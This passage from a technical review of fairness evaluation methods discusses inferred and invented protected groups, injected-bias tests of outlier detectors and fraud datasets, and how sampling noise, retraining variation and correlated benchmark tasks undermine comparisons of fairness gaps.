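| Conclusion | Random groups | Groups assigned by label | Groups assigned by features |
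|---|---|---|---|
| A higher α lowers the measured bias | True of any groups | True of any groups | True of any groups |
| Lower bias usually costs AUC | Shows the cost of removing a chance difference | Built in by the unequal base rates | Holds for the chosen regions of the data |
| Extra weight on high scores lowers the cost | Not a test, as there is no true bias | Possible, if the cost formula is upside down | Possible, if the cost formula is upside down |
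| The correction equalises error rates | Nothing to equalise | Nothing to equalise | Possible, but not measured |
| Detection becomes fairer to ethnic groups | No support | No support | No support |

The second conclusion, about the drop in AUC, is the most useful for someone choosing a method, but it also depends most on the missing rule. If the groups came from the labels, the drop reflects the percentages Liu and colleagues picked more than it reflects their method. If the groups came from the features, the drop is a real finding about those eighteen detectors on those regions, and other researchers could compare their own methods with it if they knew which rows were in which group.

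The equal opportunity gap would have helped to show whether the groups were assigned by features. Liu and colleagues reasonably rule it out inside their method because a detector in use has no labels. But they had labels for their experiments and used them to calculate AUC. They could also have used them to report the share of outliers found in each group before and after the correction. A large gap, well beyond its standard error, would have suggested assignment by features.

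### Inferred groups

An invented group assignment can't be checked for accuracy, because there is no fact about the row for it to match. An inferred group is an estimate of something real, such as a borrower's race, so a researcher with the right data can measure how often it is wrong. Shekhar and colleagues' dialect groups are inferred, since each tweet's author either belonged to the group or did not.

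*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) infers groups by joining two tables. For example, a bank might know its customers' savings, housing and loan decisions but not their age, while a census table records age and housing, so housing can link the two. One method keeps the bank's rows and randomly assigns each customer an age group, in proportion to the ages of people in the census table with the same kind of housing. This assumes that, among people with the same kind of housing, age is unrelated to savings and loan decisions.

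An example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose half of a bank's applicants rent and half own their homes. The census shows that 30% of renters and 10% of owners are young. The bank approves 60% of renters and 80% of owners.

| | Age makes no difference within each type of housing | The bank is stricter with young applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Young renters approved | 60% | 50% |
| Older renters approved | 60% | 64.3% |
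| Young owners approved | 80% | 70% |
| Older owners approved | 80% | 81.1% |
| All young applicants approved | 65% | 55% |
| All older applicants approved | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| Gap | 6.3 points | 18.8 points |

The bank's table and the census table are identical in both columns. The join would produce a gap of about 6 points in either case, because its result can only reflect differences that arise through housing. If the bank were stricter with young people than with others who had the same housing, the join would not show it.

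Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that in general two such tables do not determine the gap, except under unrealistically strong conditions. Otherwise, a researcher can calculate only the range of gaps that fit both tables. In the example, the approval rate for young applicants could be anywhere from 87.5 percentage points lower than the rate for older applicants to 37.5 points higher. A better link between the tables, such as surname and address together, would narrow the range.

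Ramineni and colleagues tested their joins by splitting complete datasets in two, rejoining the halves through one shared column and comparing the results with real rows they had held back. On COMPAS, the best join reproduced the racial gap in a classifier's error rates, measured as the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, to within 0.001. But the shared column in that test was the COMPAS risk score, which no census records, so a real auditor would have to use a less informative column.

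German Credit was harder. The six joins misjudged the gap between younger and older borrowers by 0.106 to 0.150. A baseline that treated all columns as unrelated was off by 0.139, and three of the joins did worse than that. Ramineni and colleagues still conclude that their method beat the baselines on age. The shared column was housing or property, and the age groups probably differed in ways that neither captures. The joins came closer on sex, with errors of 0.005 to 0.048, but the baseline's error was only 0.007, and the sex column comes from the faulty codes.

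In a second paper, also called *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), the same team calculated a range instead of a single answer. In 25,000 simulated cases with three two-valued columns, the range always contained the true demographic parity gap. Its average width was 0.569, so a typical range might run from one group's approval rate being 20 points lower than the other's to 37 points higher. Some ranges are more useful. For sex in the Adult data, every possible ratio between the two groups' rates was below 0.8, so the classifier failed the 80 percent rule whatever the missing data contained.

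### Checking inferred race against reported race

US lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. Kallus and colleagues describe how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in a car-loan case against Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) checked a similar method, which also uses first names, on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of the 433,825 who reported being Black, the method classified 65% as Black and 32% as white. Xin and colleagues then compared car insurance premiums, using average monthly prices for a standard driver of each voter's age and sex in the same postal area.

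| How race was determined | Black–white gap in monthly premium |
|---|---|
| Reported by the voter | $2.66 |
| Inferred, if errors only mixed the groups | $1.71 |
| Inferred, as measured | $3.42 |

Misclassification alone would shrink the gap, because each inferred group contains people who belong in the other. But the measured gap was 29% too large. The method is more likely to classify someone as Black in an area with many Black residents, so its errors depend on where people live, and premiums do too. This widened the gap by more than misclassification alone would have shrunk it. The effect may be unusually strong here, because premiums in this data vary only with location, age and sex. But an auditor without the reported race could not have told whether $3.42 was too high or too low.

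Sometimes individual records are unavailable but totals exist. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) studies a system that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to choose students for fraud checks. The system gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. The auditors had no individual data on migration background, so they used a clustering program that repeatedly split the students to find groups with unusually high rates of "high risk" classification. The cluster with the highest rate had more students in vocational education and more living near their parents.

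That cluster resembles an invented group assigned by features, and finding it was not surprising, since the system scored students on those features. The finding was informative because of a separate check against totals by migration background, supplied by Statistics Netherlands. The totals showed that the system also disadvantaged students with a non-European background, and that the cluster's characteristics matched theirs. The cluster therefore corresponded to something outside the data, although the totals could not show which students in it belonged to that group. The Dutch government later apologised and set aside €61 million for compensation.

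### What each kind of group can be checked against

| | Inferred group | Invented group |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rows | Recorded or self-reported membership, at least for a sample | Only the author's own list of who is in which group |
| Totals | Census or other official figures | The group sizes and base rates the author intended |
| The measured gap | The gap in data with recorded groups, or the range that fits the available tables | The gap that the assignment rule implies |
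| Repeating the test | Another population with known membership | A new assignment under the same rule |

Each check in the last column requires a published rule. With that rule, a researcher can calculate the true gap in advance, as in the fetal heart example, and then see whether a method finds it. This is an advantage over inferred groups, whose true gap is usually unknown. For this reason, *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) adds documented biases to simulated data that starts out unbiased. For Liu and colleagues' six datasets, even a list of the group assignments would help, because anyone could compare it with the labels and features and work out much of the rule.

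## Injecting a known bias to test a method

An invented group with a published rule makes a controlled experiment possible. A gap between younger and older borrowers in German Credit could come from the bank's decisions, the oversampling of bad loans, the age cutoff of 25 or the model. If a researcher creates two identical groups, changes one thing about one of them and finds a gap, the researcher knows the cause. Chemists do the same when they add a measured amount of lead to clean water to check that an instrument detects it. This is the strongest argument for artificial groups, and it holds even if the groups don't represent real people.

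### Four biases and four outlier detectors

*Outlier Detection Bias Busted* applies the idea to outlier detection. It starts with two simulated groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each, with the same share of outliers (5% or 10%). Each person has 15 features. Five depend on the person's group but not on whether the person is an outlier, five distinguish outliers from inliers, and five are irrelevant. The paper defines a fair detector as one that flags people using only the five features that distinguish outliers.

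The paper tests two kinds of outliers separately. Clustered outliers resemble each other, as members of a fraud ring might, because their values on the five relevant features centre on 3 instead of 0. Scattered outliers have unusually variable values on a random selection of those features, so they differ from each other as well as from the inliers.

The experiment then changes group B in one of four ways.

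| Bias | Change to group B | Strength | Real process it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sample size | Delete people at random | 1% to 80% of the group | Collecting too little data on a minority |
| Under-representation | Delete outliers only | 1% to 80% of the outliers | Offenders in one group being better at hiding |
| Feature measurement | Add noise to the features, or raise the relevant ones | Nine noise levels, five shifts | A test or survey that measures one group badly |
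| Membership obfuscation | Give some people group-related features typical of A | 5% to 40% of the group | People disguising their group for fear of discrimination |

With a base rate of 10%, the strongest under-representation leaves 20 outliers in B against 100 in A.

The four detectors are LOF, an isolation forest, an autoencoder and FAIROD, which adds fairness penalties to an autoencoder. Each flags as many people as there are true outliers. The table shows the main effects. Precision is the share of flagged people who are true outliers.

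| Bias in group B | LOF | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | FAIROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sample size | Flags fewer in B; more false alarms in A | Flags far too many in B | Flags too many in B | Little effect |
| Under-representation | Lower precision in B | Lower precision in B | Lower precision in B | Lower precision in B |
| Noise, clustered outliers | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
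| Noise, scattered outliers | More false alarms and more missed outliers in B | Flags too many in B | Unfair to B and less accurate | Unfair to B and less accurate |
| Membership obfuscation, clustered outliers | Many false alarms in B; misses outliers in both groups | Slight effect | More false alarms in B | More false alarms in B |

In the first row, the same deletion hurts different groups depending on the detector. Deleting people from B thins out its region of the data, so an isolation forest isolates those who remain in fewer splits and flags too many of them. LOF, however, compares each person only with nearby people, so when the inliers of B are far apart, an outlier at some distance from them no longer stands out.

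A formula in the paper's proofs makes this precise for clustered outliers. In simplified form, an outlier's expected LOF score is

m/k + (1 − m/k) × Δ/d

where m is the number of outliers in the cluster, k is the number of neighbours LOF considers, Δ is the distance from the outliers to the inliers and d is the typical distance between inliers. An inlier scores about 1. Suppose there are 100 outliers, k is 200 and Δ is 3. If d is 1, the outliers score 2 and are easy to find. In a sparser group with a d of 2, they score only 1.25, and with a d of 3 they score 1, the same as everyone else. The formula requires k to be larger than m. With fewer neighbours, LOF compares the outliers only with each other and misses the whole cluster.

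Under-representation lowers precision partly because it makes the base rates unequal. At the strongest setting, a detector that flagged 120 people at the same rate in both groups would flag about 57 in B, where only 20 true outliers remain. The paper repeats the test with groups whose base rates differ from the start, with much the same results. A detector's errors therefore don't show whether outliers are missing from the data or never existed.

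The finding that noise has little effect on clustered outliers is less certain. In this test, the outliers centre on 10 instead of 3 so that they stay distinct from the inliers as the noise increases. They are much easier to find than the clustered outliers in the other tests, which could explain part of the detectors' apparent robustness.

The detectors' settings complicate the comparison too. For every detector except the isolation forest, the researchers used the labels to choose the best settings for each dataset. This prevents poor settings from causing a gap, but the settings then change along with the bias. LOF uses 240 neighbours when the random deletion removes 1% of group B and 154 when it removes 80%. Repeating the test with fixed settings would show how much of the effect comes from the bias alone.

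### The Bank Account Fraud suite

Simulated groups can be too simple to challenge a method. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more realistic test, the Bank Account Fraud suite. Its six tables of a million rows each are based on eight months of real online applications to open an account at a large bank. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent, typically made by someone using a stolen or made-up identity to spend the credit that came with the account.

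They reduced the data to 30 columns, added random noise to protect applicants' privacy, and put ages and incomes into bands. They then trained a generative network, a program that learns to produce new rows resembling the originals. From 2.5 million generated rows, they kept a million that approximately matched the bank's monthly application numbers and fraud rates, and these became the base table. The five variants come from the same network, with different sampling or extra columns.

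| Version | Share aged over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 or under | Fraud rate, over 50 | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's data (approximate) | 20% | 1% | 2% | |
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud is easier to recognise in the younger group |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% | 1.7%, then 1.5% | Fraud rates become equal in the last two months |
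| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As III, but only for the first six months |

Variants III and V differ from the others in separability, which is how easily a model can tell fraudulent applications from honest ones. Jesus and colleagues controlled it by adding two columns whose averages depend on both the group and the label.

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 models without fairness corrections on the first six months of each table and tested them on the last two. At the thresholds used, the models wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants overall. On the base table, the most accurate models flagged honest applicants older than 50 at more than three times the rate of younger ones. Many models were fairer on Variant I, where the two groups' fraud rates are equal. On Variant II, the older group's fraud rate is about five times the younger group's, and the researchers were surprised that the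 models were about as fair there as on the base table.

That surprise is hard to explain because Variant II has both a larger difference in fraud rates than the base table and equal group sizes, and either change could affect the gap. Variant I also changes both. The suite is more informative about changes over time, because Variants III and V have the same design until the last two months. Models detected much less fraud on V, where the extra columns stop being useful when the test begins.

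The base table reproduces whatever biases were in the bank's data, so it cannot serve as an unbiased control. It also has selective labels, although the bank's checks before recording an application were minimal. The suite can still show whether a method handles a particular change in a realistic setting, but not how the method would perform if the original data were unbiased.

### Scoring against clean labels

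If the injected bias changes the labels, a method tested on the altered data may score better for reproducing the bias. Suppose half the good risks aged 25 or under in German Credit are relabeled as bad, and a model learns to reproduce the new labels exactly. Its equal opportunity gap is zero when measured against the new labels, because it correctly identifies every good risk in both age groups. When measured against the original labels, it identifies all the older good risks but only half the younger ones, a gap of 50 percentage points.

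Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, avoid this problem by altering only the training data. In one example, as they removed more of one group, a correction appeared to improve the model when they scored it on biased data, but it brought no significant improvement on the untouched data.

Their main experiment tests a theorem that Blum and Stangl had proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019). If the training data is missing many of a minority's positive cases, such as people who would repay a loan, an ordinary model will predict too few positives in the minority. According to the theorem, requiring equalized odds can correct this and recover the best possible classifier for the true population. Randomly deleting positive cases changes their number but not the share of them that a given model would find, so a model that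 satisfies equalized odds on the damaged data should also satisfy it on the full data.

The theorem assumes equal base rates and unlimited data. Akpinar and colleagues simulated cases with equal base rates to find out how much data the correction needs in practice. They measured how often the corrected model's predictions matched those of the best possible classifier, averaged over different amounts of deletion.

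| Training rows | Agreement with the best possible classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 rows and 90% of the minority's positive cases deleted, agreement for the minority was only about 64%. The minority was a fifth of the data and about half of its cases were positive, so the deletion would leave about three positive examples. Even with 3,000 rows, the uncorrected model did better than the corrected one when no more than 20% of the minority's positives were missing.

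These figures probably overstate how much data a typical problem needs, because the simulation also flips 40% of all labels at random. Even the best classifier would match only 60% of the recorded labels. But more data would not help if the base rates differed, because the best classifier would then violate equalized odds and the correction would push the model away from that classifier.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran similar tests on real datasets, including German Credit and Communities and Crime. They removed 0% to 100% of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed 0% to 100% of its positive labels to negative, and varied how well the other columns predicted group membership. They left the test data unchanged. Changing labels did far more harm than removing people, especially when other columns revealed the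 group.

This is compatible with the sandbox experiment, where missing data did considerable damage, because the two teams use "under-representation" to mean different things. Ceccon and colleagues remove people regardless of their outcome, which leaves the group's base rate about the same. If the same features predict repayment in both groups, a model can learn most of that relationship from the other group. Akpinar and colleagues remove only positive cases, which makes the minority look less likely to succeed.

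A real table may already contain bias before researchers add their own. The unchanged test labels in German Credit are free of the bias that Ceccon and colleagues added, but they still come from borrowers whom the bank had approved, and any earlier bias could interact with the new one. For this reason, Akpinar and colleagues recommend simulated data unless the researcher understands the biases in a real table very well.

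### A control without the bias

The two-feature simulation in *FACT* shows why an experiment also needs a version without the injected bias. Each simulated person has an outcome y and two features, drawn from the following normal distributions.

| Outcome | Mean of the features | Variances | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | (2, 2) | 5 and 5 | 1 |
| y = 0 | (−2, −2) | 10 and 3 | 1 |

The groups assigned by coin flip form the unbiased version, and the groups split by the first feature form the biased one. The purpose is to compare how much different fairness conditions reduce accuracy when the group is unrelated to the features and when it is related to them.

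As expected, demographic parity reduced accuracy much less in the unbiased version. In the biased version, the base rates differ, so even someone who knew every outcome would have to make mistakes to satisfy parity. If the two outcomes are equally common overall, the way to satisfy it with the fewest mistakes is to raise the smaller group's rate of positive predictions from 20% to 76%, which gives about a quarter of all people wrong predictions.

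Requiring demographic parity and equalized odds together produced a different result. Accuracy fell sharply in both versions, although one of them had no injected bias. *FACT* attributes this to how demanding equalized odds is, but a chance difference in base rates is enough to explain it. Equalized odds makes the true positive rate t and the false positive rate f the same in both groups, so the demographic parity gap has the same form as for groups assigned by label:

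(r1 − r0)(t − f)

Coin flips rarely produce exactly equal base rates (r1 and r0) in a finite sample. If the rates differ at all, the gap can be zero only if t equals f, so that the predictions contain no information about the outcome. A researcher who tested only the biased version might have blamed the whole loss on the link between group and features.

### Conditions for a valid test

A valid injection test has a published rule, a stated causal story, a known right answer, a range of bias strengths and a control without the bias. Liu and colleagues' six datasets with invented groups don't qualify, because they have no published rule that would let anyone else reconstruct the groups.

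Even a published rule can be ambiguous. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* describes its measurement noise as multiplying the variance of group B's features by a factor between 0 and 6. As written, a factor of 0 would remove all the variance and a factor of 0.5 would halve it, so the software probably adds 1 to the factor first. Readers can check this in the public code.

The causal story links the change in the data to something that could happen. In the bank data, for example, older applicants have a higher fraud rate, possibly because fraudsters impersonate older people to get larger credit limits. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) builds the story into the simulation by generating the data from a model of a loan application process with systemic biases across two groups.

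A test can also be too easy if the injected bias is the one the method was designed to correct. *FairSelect* (2026), which simulates clinical data, includes a baseline without a dominant bias and designs each biased dataset around the problem that a particular correction is meant to fix. This is a good way to check that a correction works as intended, but a hospital may not know which bias it has, so each correction should also be tested on biases it was not designed for. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) includes a test of this kind. Its method needs an estimate of how often labels are wrong, and the experiment varies that estimate while keeping the true probability at 0.3.

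Depending on what the test measures, the right answer could be the original labels, the best possible classifier, or a gap the researcher can calculate in advance. The Bank Account Fraud suite has labels for its generated applications, but no known value for the false alarm gap a fair model should have.

Testing a method at a range of bias strengths shows where it starts to fail, and makes it harder to pick a strength at which it happens to do well. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) separately varies the shares of positive and negative cases kept in the disadvantaged group, from 10% to 100%, and repeats each combination five times. The Bank Account Fraud suite, by contrast, has one fixed strength per variant.

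### Does the injected bias have to look real?

The main objection to these experiments is that the injected bias may not resemble any bias in the world. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, for example, the two groups' averages are 15 standard deviations apart on each of the five group-related features, so the groups form completely separate populations. Real groups overlap far more. The paper finds that raising group B's values on the relevant features has no effect on the detectors, but it notes that this holds only if the groups are far enough apart. If they overlapped, a raised value could make an ordinary member of B look unusual among members of A.

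A dataset does not have to resemble real data to test a mechanism, just as a chemist can add lead to clean water to show that an instrument misses it. One simulated dataset is enough to show that LOF can overlook outliers in a sparse group, and the formula can be used to work out when this happens. Natural differences in density would have the same effect as deleting people from the data.

That reply covers what can happen and why, but not how large the gap would be at a bank. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* acknowledges that its simple simulations limit external validity. The results also offer little help in choosing a detector, because none of the four did best against every bias, so a bank would first have to find out which bias its own data has.

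In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) looked for the causes of gaps in real data instead of injecting a bias. They ran two detectors on 63,233 photographs of faces and compared how often each flagged people with and without various attributes. In one collection of celebrity photographs, an autoencoder flagged people with beards about 3.2 times as often as people without. The other detector's ratio on the same photographs was about 1.3, and both detectors' ratios were below 1.1 in a second collection. As in the simulations, the gap depended on the combination of detector and data.

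Their explanation of the causes was less successful. They expected small group size, irrelevant features such as hats, and wrong group labels to make a group's photographs harder to compress, which would lead a detector to flag them. All of these properties were correlated with unfairness, but the results did not support the expected order of causes. A simulation that assumed this order would have reproduced it without showing that it was wrong for the photographs.

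## Comparing methods when the measured gaps are noisy

Most fairness papers compare methods on real datasets, where nobody knows in advance what gap a fair model should show, and they usually favour the method that leaves the smallest gap. But each gap is measured on a limited number of people, and a different sample from the same population would give a different gap. On a small dataset, this variation can be larger than the differences between methods.

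### How much a gap can vary on German Credit

A researcher who keeps 30% of German Credit for testing has 300 borrowers. With the usual cut at age 25, about 57 of them are in the younger group, including about 24 bad risks. The 243 older borrowers include about 66. Suppose a model is equally good at finding bad risks in both groups and finds half of them. Its true equal opportunity gap is zero, but the measured gap has a standard error of

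√(0.5 × 0.5/24 + 0.5 × 0.5/66) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points. About one test set in 20 would show a gap of more than 23 points. In papers that report only the size of a gap and not its direction, this model would have an average gap of about 9.5 points.

| Measure | People it uses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, if the model is right 75% of the time | 300 | 2.5 points |
| Demographic parity gap, if the model flags 30% of each group | 57 and 243 | 6.7 points |
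| Equal opportunity gap, if the model finds half the bad risks | 24 and 66 | 11.9 points |

The same test set can therefore be adequate for comparing accuracy but nearly useless for comparing equal opportunity gaps. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 24 younger bad risks. Counting good risks as the positive outcome helps somewhat, because the test set has about 33 younger and 177 older ones. If the model finds 80% of each group, the standard error of the gap is about 8 points. Measuring the gap in the share of bad risks found to within 5 points either way would take a test set of about 6,500 borrowers, more than six times the whole dataset.

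### Confidence intervals and paired comparisons

A confidence interval is the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose a researcher tests a model on these borrowers, with and without a fairness correction.

| | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Younger bad risks found | 12 of 24 (50%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
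| Older bad risks found | 43 of 66 (65%) | 43 of 66 (65%) |
| Gap (older minus younger) | 15 points | −2 points |

The interval for the uncorrected model's gap runs from −8 to 38 points, so that model may not have had a gap, even though the correction seems to have removed one.

The researcher wants to know how much the correction changed the gap, and two separate intervals answer this poorly. Both models classified the same borrowers, and a borrower who is hard for one model to classify tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking at each borrower's two results together. Treating the results as if they came from different borrowers would give the 17-point change a standard error of 16 points.

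Suppose the corrected model found five younger bad risks that the original missed and missed one that the original found. Among the older bad risks, it gained two and lost two. The paired standard error is then 10 points, and the interval for the improvement, from −3 to 36 points, is much narrower but still includes zero.

McNemar's test applies the same idea to one group at a time and counts only the cases on which two methods disagree. The methods disagree on six of the younger bad risks, and five of those cases favour the correction. Six flips of a fair coin would give at least five heads about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

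### What repeated splits can and cannot fix

A single split into training and test data may happen to favor one method, so researchers often repeat the experiment with new random splits. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran several fairness methods and ordinary classifiers on five datasets, using ten random splits for each, with two-thirds of the data for training. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and a single method's results varied widely from split to split. On Adult, one method offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness by sex, but its fairness varied so much that Friedler and colleagues considered it less attractive. They recommend reporting both the average and the variation over a moderate number of splits.

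Repeated splits reduce the effect of chance in any one split, but they don't add borrowers to the dataset. Over ten splits of German Credit, each borrower appears in about three test sets. Even testing every borrower once would include only 80 younger bad risks and 220 older ones, and the standard error of the gap would still be about 6.5 percentage points.

Treating the splits as independent hides this limit. For a model whose predictions never changed, the gap would vary between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Dividing by the square root of the number of splits gives a standard error of 0.03 for ten splits and 0.01 for a hundred. A researcher could make almost any difference look statistically significant by running more splits. A common correction multiplies the standard deviation by

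√(1/J + test size/training size)

where J is the number of splits. This gives 0.073 for ten splits and 0.066 for a hundred, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the size of the table.

*Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) repeats a 70/30 split ten times and compares the results with the Mann–Whitney test. Using ten splits is better than relying on one, but the test assumes the results are independent and ignores any pairing between methods.

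*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) also warns that random test sets can give inaccurate fairness figures, and proposes choosing the test set by propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated chance that someone with given features belongs to a particular group, and matching on it compares similar people across groups. This comparison may be useful, but it doesn't measure the gap among everyone in the table. Leaving out people who have no match also makes the test set smaller.

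### Variation between retrained models

Friedler and colleagues drew test sets of about 10,000 people each from Adult, so small test sets probably don't fully explain the variation they saw. Each split also changes the training data, which changes the model.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured this effect by keeping the test set fixed and training 101 models on random resamples of the training data. For each person, they calculated the probability that two of the models would agree. If *a* models predict one outcome and *b* predict the other, this is

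1 − 2ab/(101 × 100)

The score is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. On COMPAS, about half the defendants scored below 0.7 with random forests, which means at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly.

The models' error rates within each group also varied widely, but averaging across models removed much of the difference between groups. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the average false positive rate was 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white ones. Cooper and colleagues also combined the models' votes and made no prediction when the agreement score fell below 0.75, which meant at least 87 of 101 models had to agree. Almost every benchmark they tried then came close to equal error rates without any fairness correction, with Adult one of two exceptions.

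This result is a serious problem for papers that start with one unfair model and show that a correction makes it fairer. Suppose retraining produces gaps anywhere from −10 to 10 points, with an average of zero. A researcher who starts with a model with a 10-point gap and retrains it with a useless correction will usually see the gap shrink. To rule this out, the researcher should retrain the uncorrected model as many times as the corrected one and compare the two sets of gaps.

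These results do not show that the benchmarks are free of unfairness. Cooper and colleagues report statistically equal fairness measures on German Credit, but in such a small dataset, failing to find a gap is weak evidence that none exists. Their combined models also leave out the people who are hardest to classify, which on COMPAS with random forests would be almost half of the defendants. Someone else would have to decide those cases, and might do so unfairly. A court would also normally use one model, so its defendants would face that model's gap rather than the average over 101 models.

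Some corrections add randomness of their own. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used tool that adjusts decisions after training by giving each group its own threshold. Identical runs gave different results even with a fixed random seed for the underlying classifiers, because the tool sometimes chooses between thresholds at random and has a separate seed. Setting that seed made the results repeatable but no more precise, since a fixed seed only repeats the same random draw.

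### Small groups, dropped or kept

Noise in small groups may be one reason researchers leave them out. Simson and colleagues examined 280 uses of datasets across 142 papers. They could reconstruct how 59 of the COMPAS papers handled race, and found eight approaches. Of these papers, 38 discarded people, another 20 merged groups, and only one kept all six racial categories. Only two groups remained in 53 of the papers, and no paper that changed the categories kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

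If a paper drops defendants from very small groups, it has no results for them, but keeping them can make the measured gap meaningless. Narla kept all six groups and measured the difference between the highest and lowest shares flagged. The test set of 1,235 defendants included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, so the share flagged in the Native American group could only be 0% or 100%.

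| Groups included | Demographic parity gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| Only those with at least 30 people | 0.385 | 0.187 |

These figures are for logistic regression. Whether the correction appears to help or harm depends on eight people, less than 1% of the test set. Narla reports both versions, so readers can see the problem. A paper could also give every group's rate with its confidence interval, and calculate the headline gap only from groups large enough to measure. The interval for a single Native American defendant would be too wide for readers to mistake the rate for a finding.

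The small groups also affect the paper's main conclusion, that the correction tends to help when the initial gap is large and to harm when it is small. Narla counted each combination of model and dataset as a case. The gap shrank in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2, and in 13 of the 14 after excluding groups of fewer than 30.

The evidence of harm is weaker. The gap grew in three of the four cases that started below 0.05, but one of them rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two increases came from the same agricultural loan data. In one of those, the correction also raised the share of businesses predicted to default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. A gap in percentage points has little room to grow when a model flags almost nobody, so the gap may have grown partly because the model flagged more businesses.

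### Choices that papers do not report

Readers can check how much such choices matter only if a paper reports them. Simson and colleagues searched the papers, their supplements and any code for three pieces of information about the 262 experiments that involved a prediction task.

| Information | Experiments where it was insufficient |
|---|---|
| The outcome being predicted | 41 (16%) |
| The protected attribute | 23 (9%) |
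| The features given to the model | 98 (37%), plus 34 that required a guess |

Code for the analysis was available for only 108 of the 280 experiments. Even the choices that papers did report were sometimes wrong. Of 22 papers that used German Credit, 10 reported taking sex or gender from a column that can't be used to determine it.

The fairness rankings of the same 13 models changed a lot between versions of the Portuguese bank data, which may be because the nine papers behind those versions handled the data differently. The papers used two releases of the table and treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute. Those that chose age divided it in three different ways. Rankings were also unstable when Simson and colleagues repeated the exercise with the methods from Friedler and colleagues.

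Some of this instability may be noise. The fairest and least fair of the 13 models typically differed by about 0.10 on their fairness measure. If all 13 were equally fair and their measured gaps varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the expected difference between the highest and lowest would also be about 0.10. Their ranking would then be random, and rankings from two versions of the data would have a correlation near zero, as Simson and colleagues found. A researcher could test this by ranking the models twice on the same version of the data with different splits. Agreement between those rankings would suggest that the differences between versions come from the choices behind them, while disagreement would suggest that the data are too noisy to rank the models. Either way, a paper that reports one ranking from one version gives readers little help in choosing a model.

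### How many tests are 120 tasks?

Testing on more datasets reduces noise only to the extent that the datasets are independent. Narla's study covers eight evaluations, but two use the same table of 18,692 law students, so Narla counts seven independent sources. Counting the law school data once reduces the nine successes in 14 cases to six in 11 or seven in 12, depending on which version is kept.

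*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A tabular foundation model is trained on many tables in advance and can then make predictions about a new table from a set of examples, without further training. Kenfack and colleagues trained theirs to hide information about the protected attribute. In one of its milder settings, the model had an average demographic parity gap of 0.077 across 120 tasks and an accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 0.121 and 77.0% for a leading model without the fairness training.

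All 120 tasks come from the 2018 American Community Survey. They combine five outcomes (income, public health coverage, moving house, employment and commuting time) with three protected attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states. Predicting income in Alabama therefore counts as three tasks, with the same outcome and mostly the same people. Many of those people also appear in Alabama's employment and commuting tasks. A method that happens to suit Alabama's data can benefit in all 15 of the state's tasks.

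The cost of this overlap depends on how strongly results from the same state are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the 120 tasks give as much information about the average as

120/(1 + 14ρ)

independent tasks, where 14 is the number of other tasks from the same state.

| Correlation within a state | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 8 |

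Suppose one method beats another on 80 of the 120 tasks. If the tasks were independent and the methods equally good, a result at least this lopsided in that method's favor would have about a 0.02% chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is only about as strong as evidence as winning 10 of 15 tasks, and equally good methods would win at least that many about 15% of the time. The formula also ignores correlation between states, and a method that suits the income task in Alabama probably suits it in Indiana too.

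Using several fairness measures doesn't solve the problem either. Friedler and colleagues found that many of them rise and fall together. Kenfack and colleagues report equal opportunity and equalized odds separately, but their equalized odds figure is the larger of two gaps, one of which is the equal opportunity gap.

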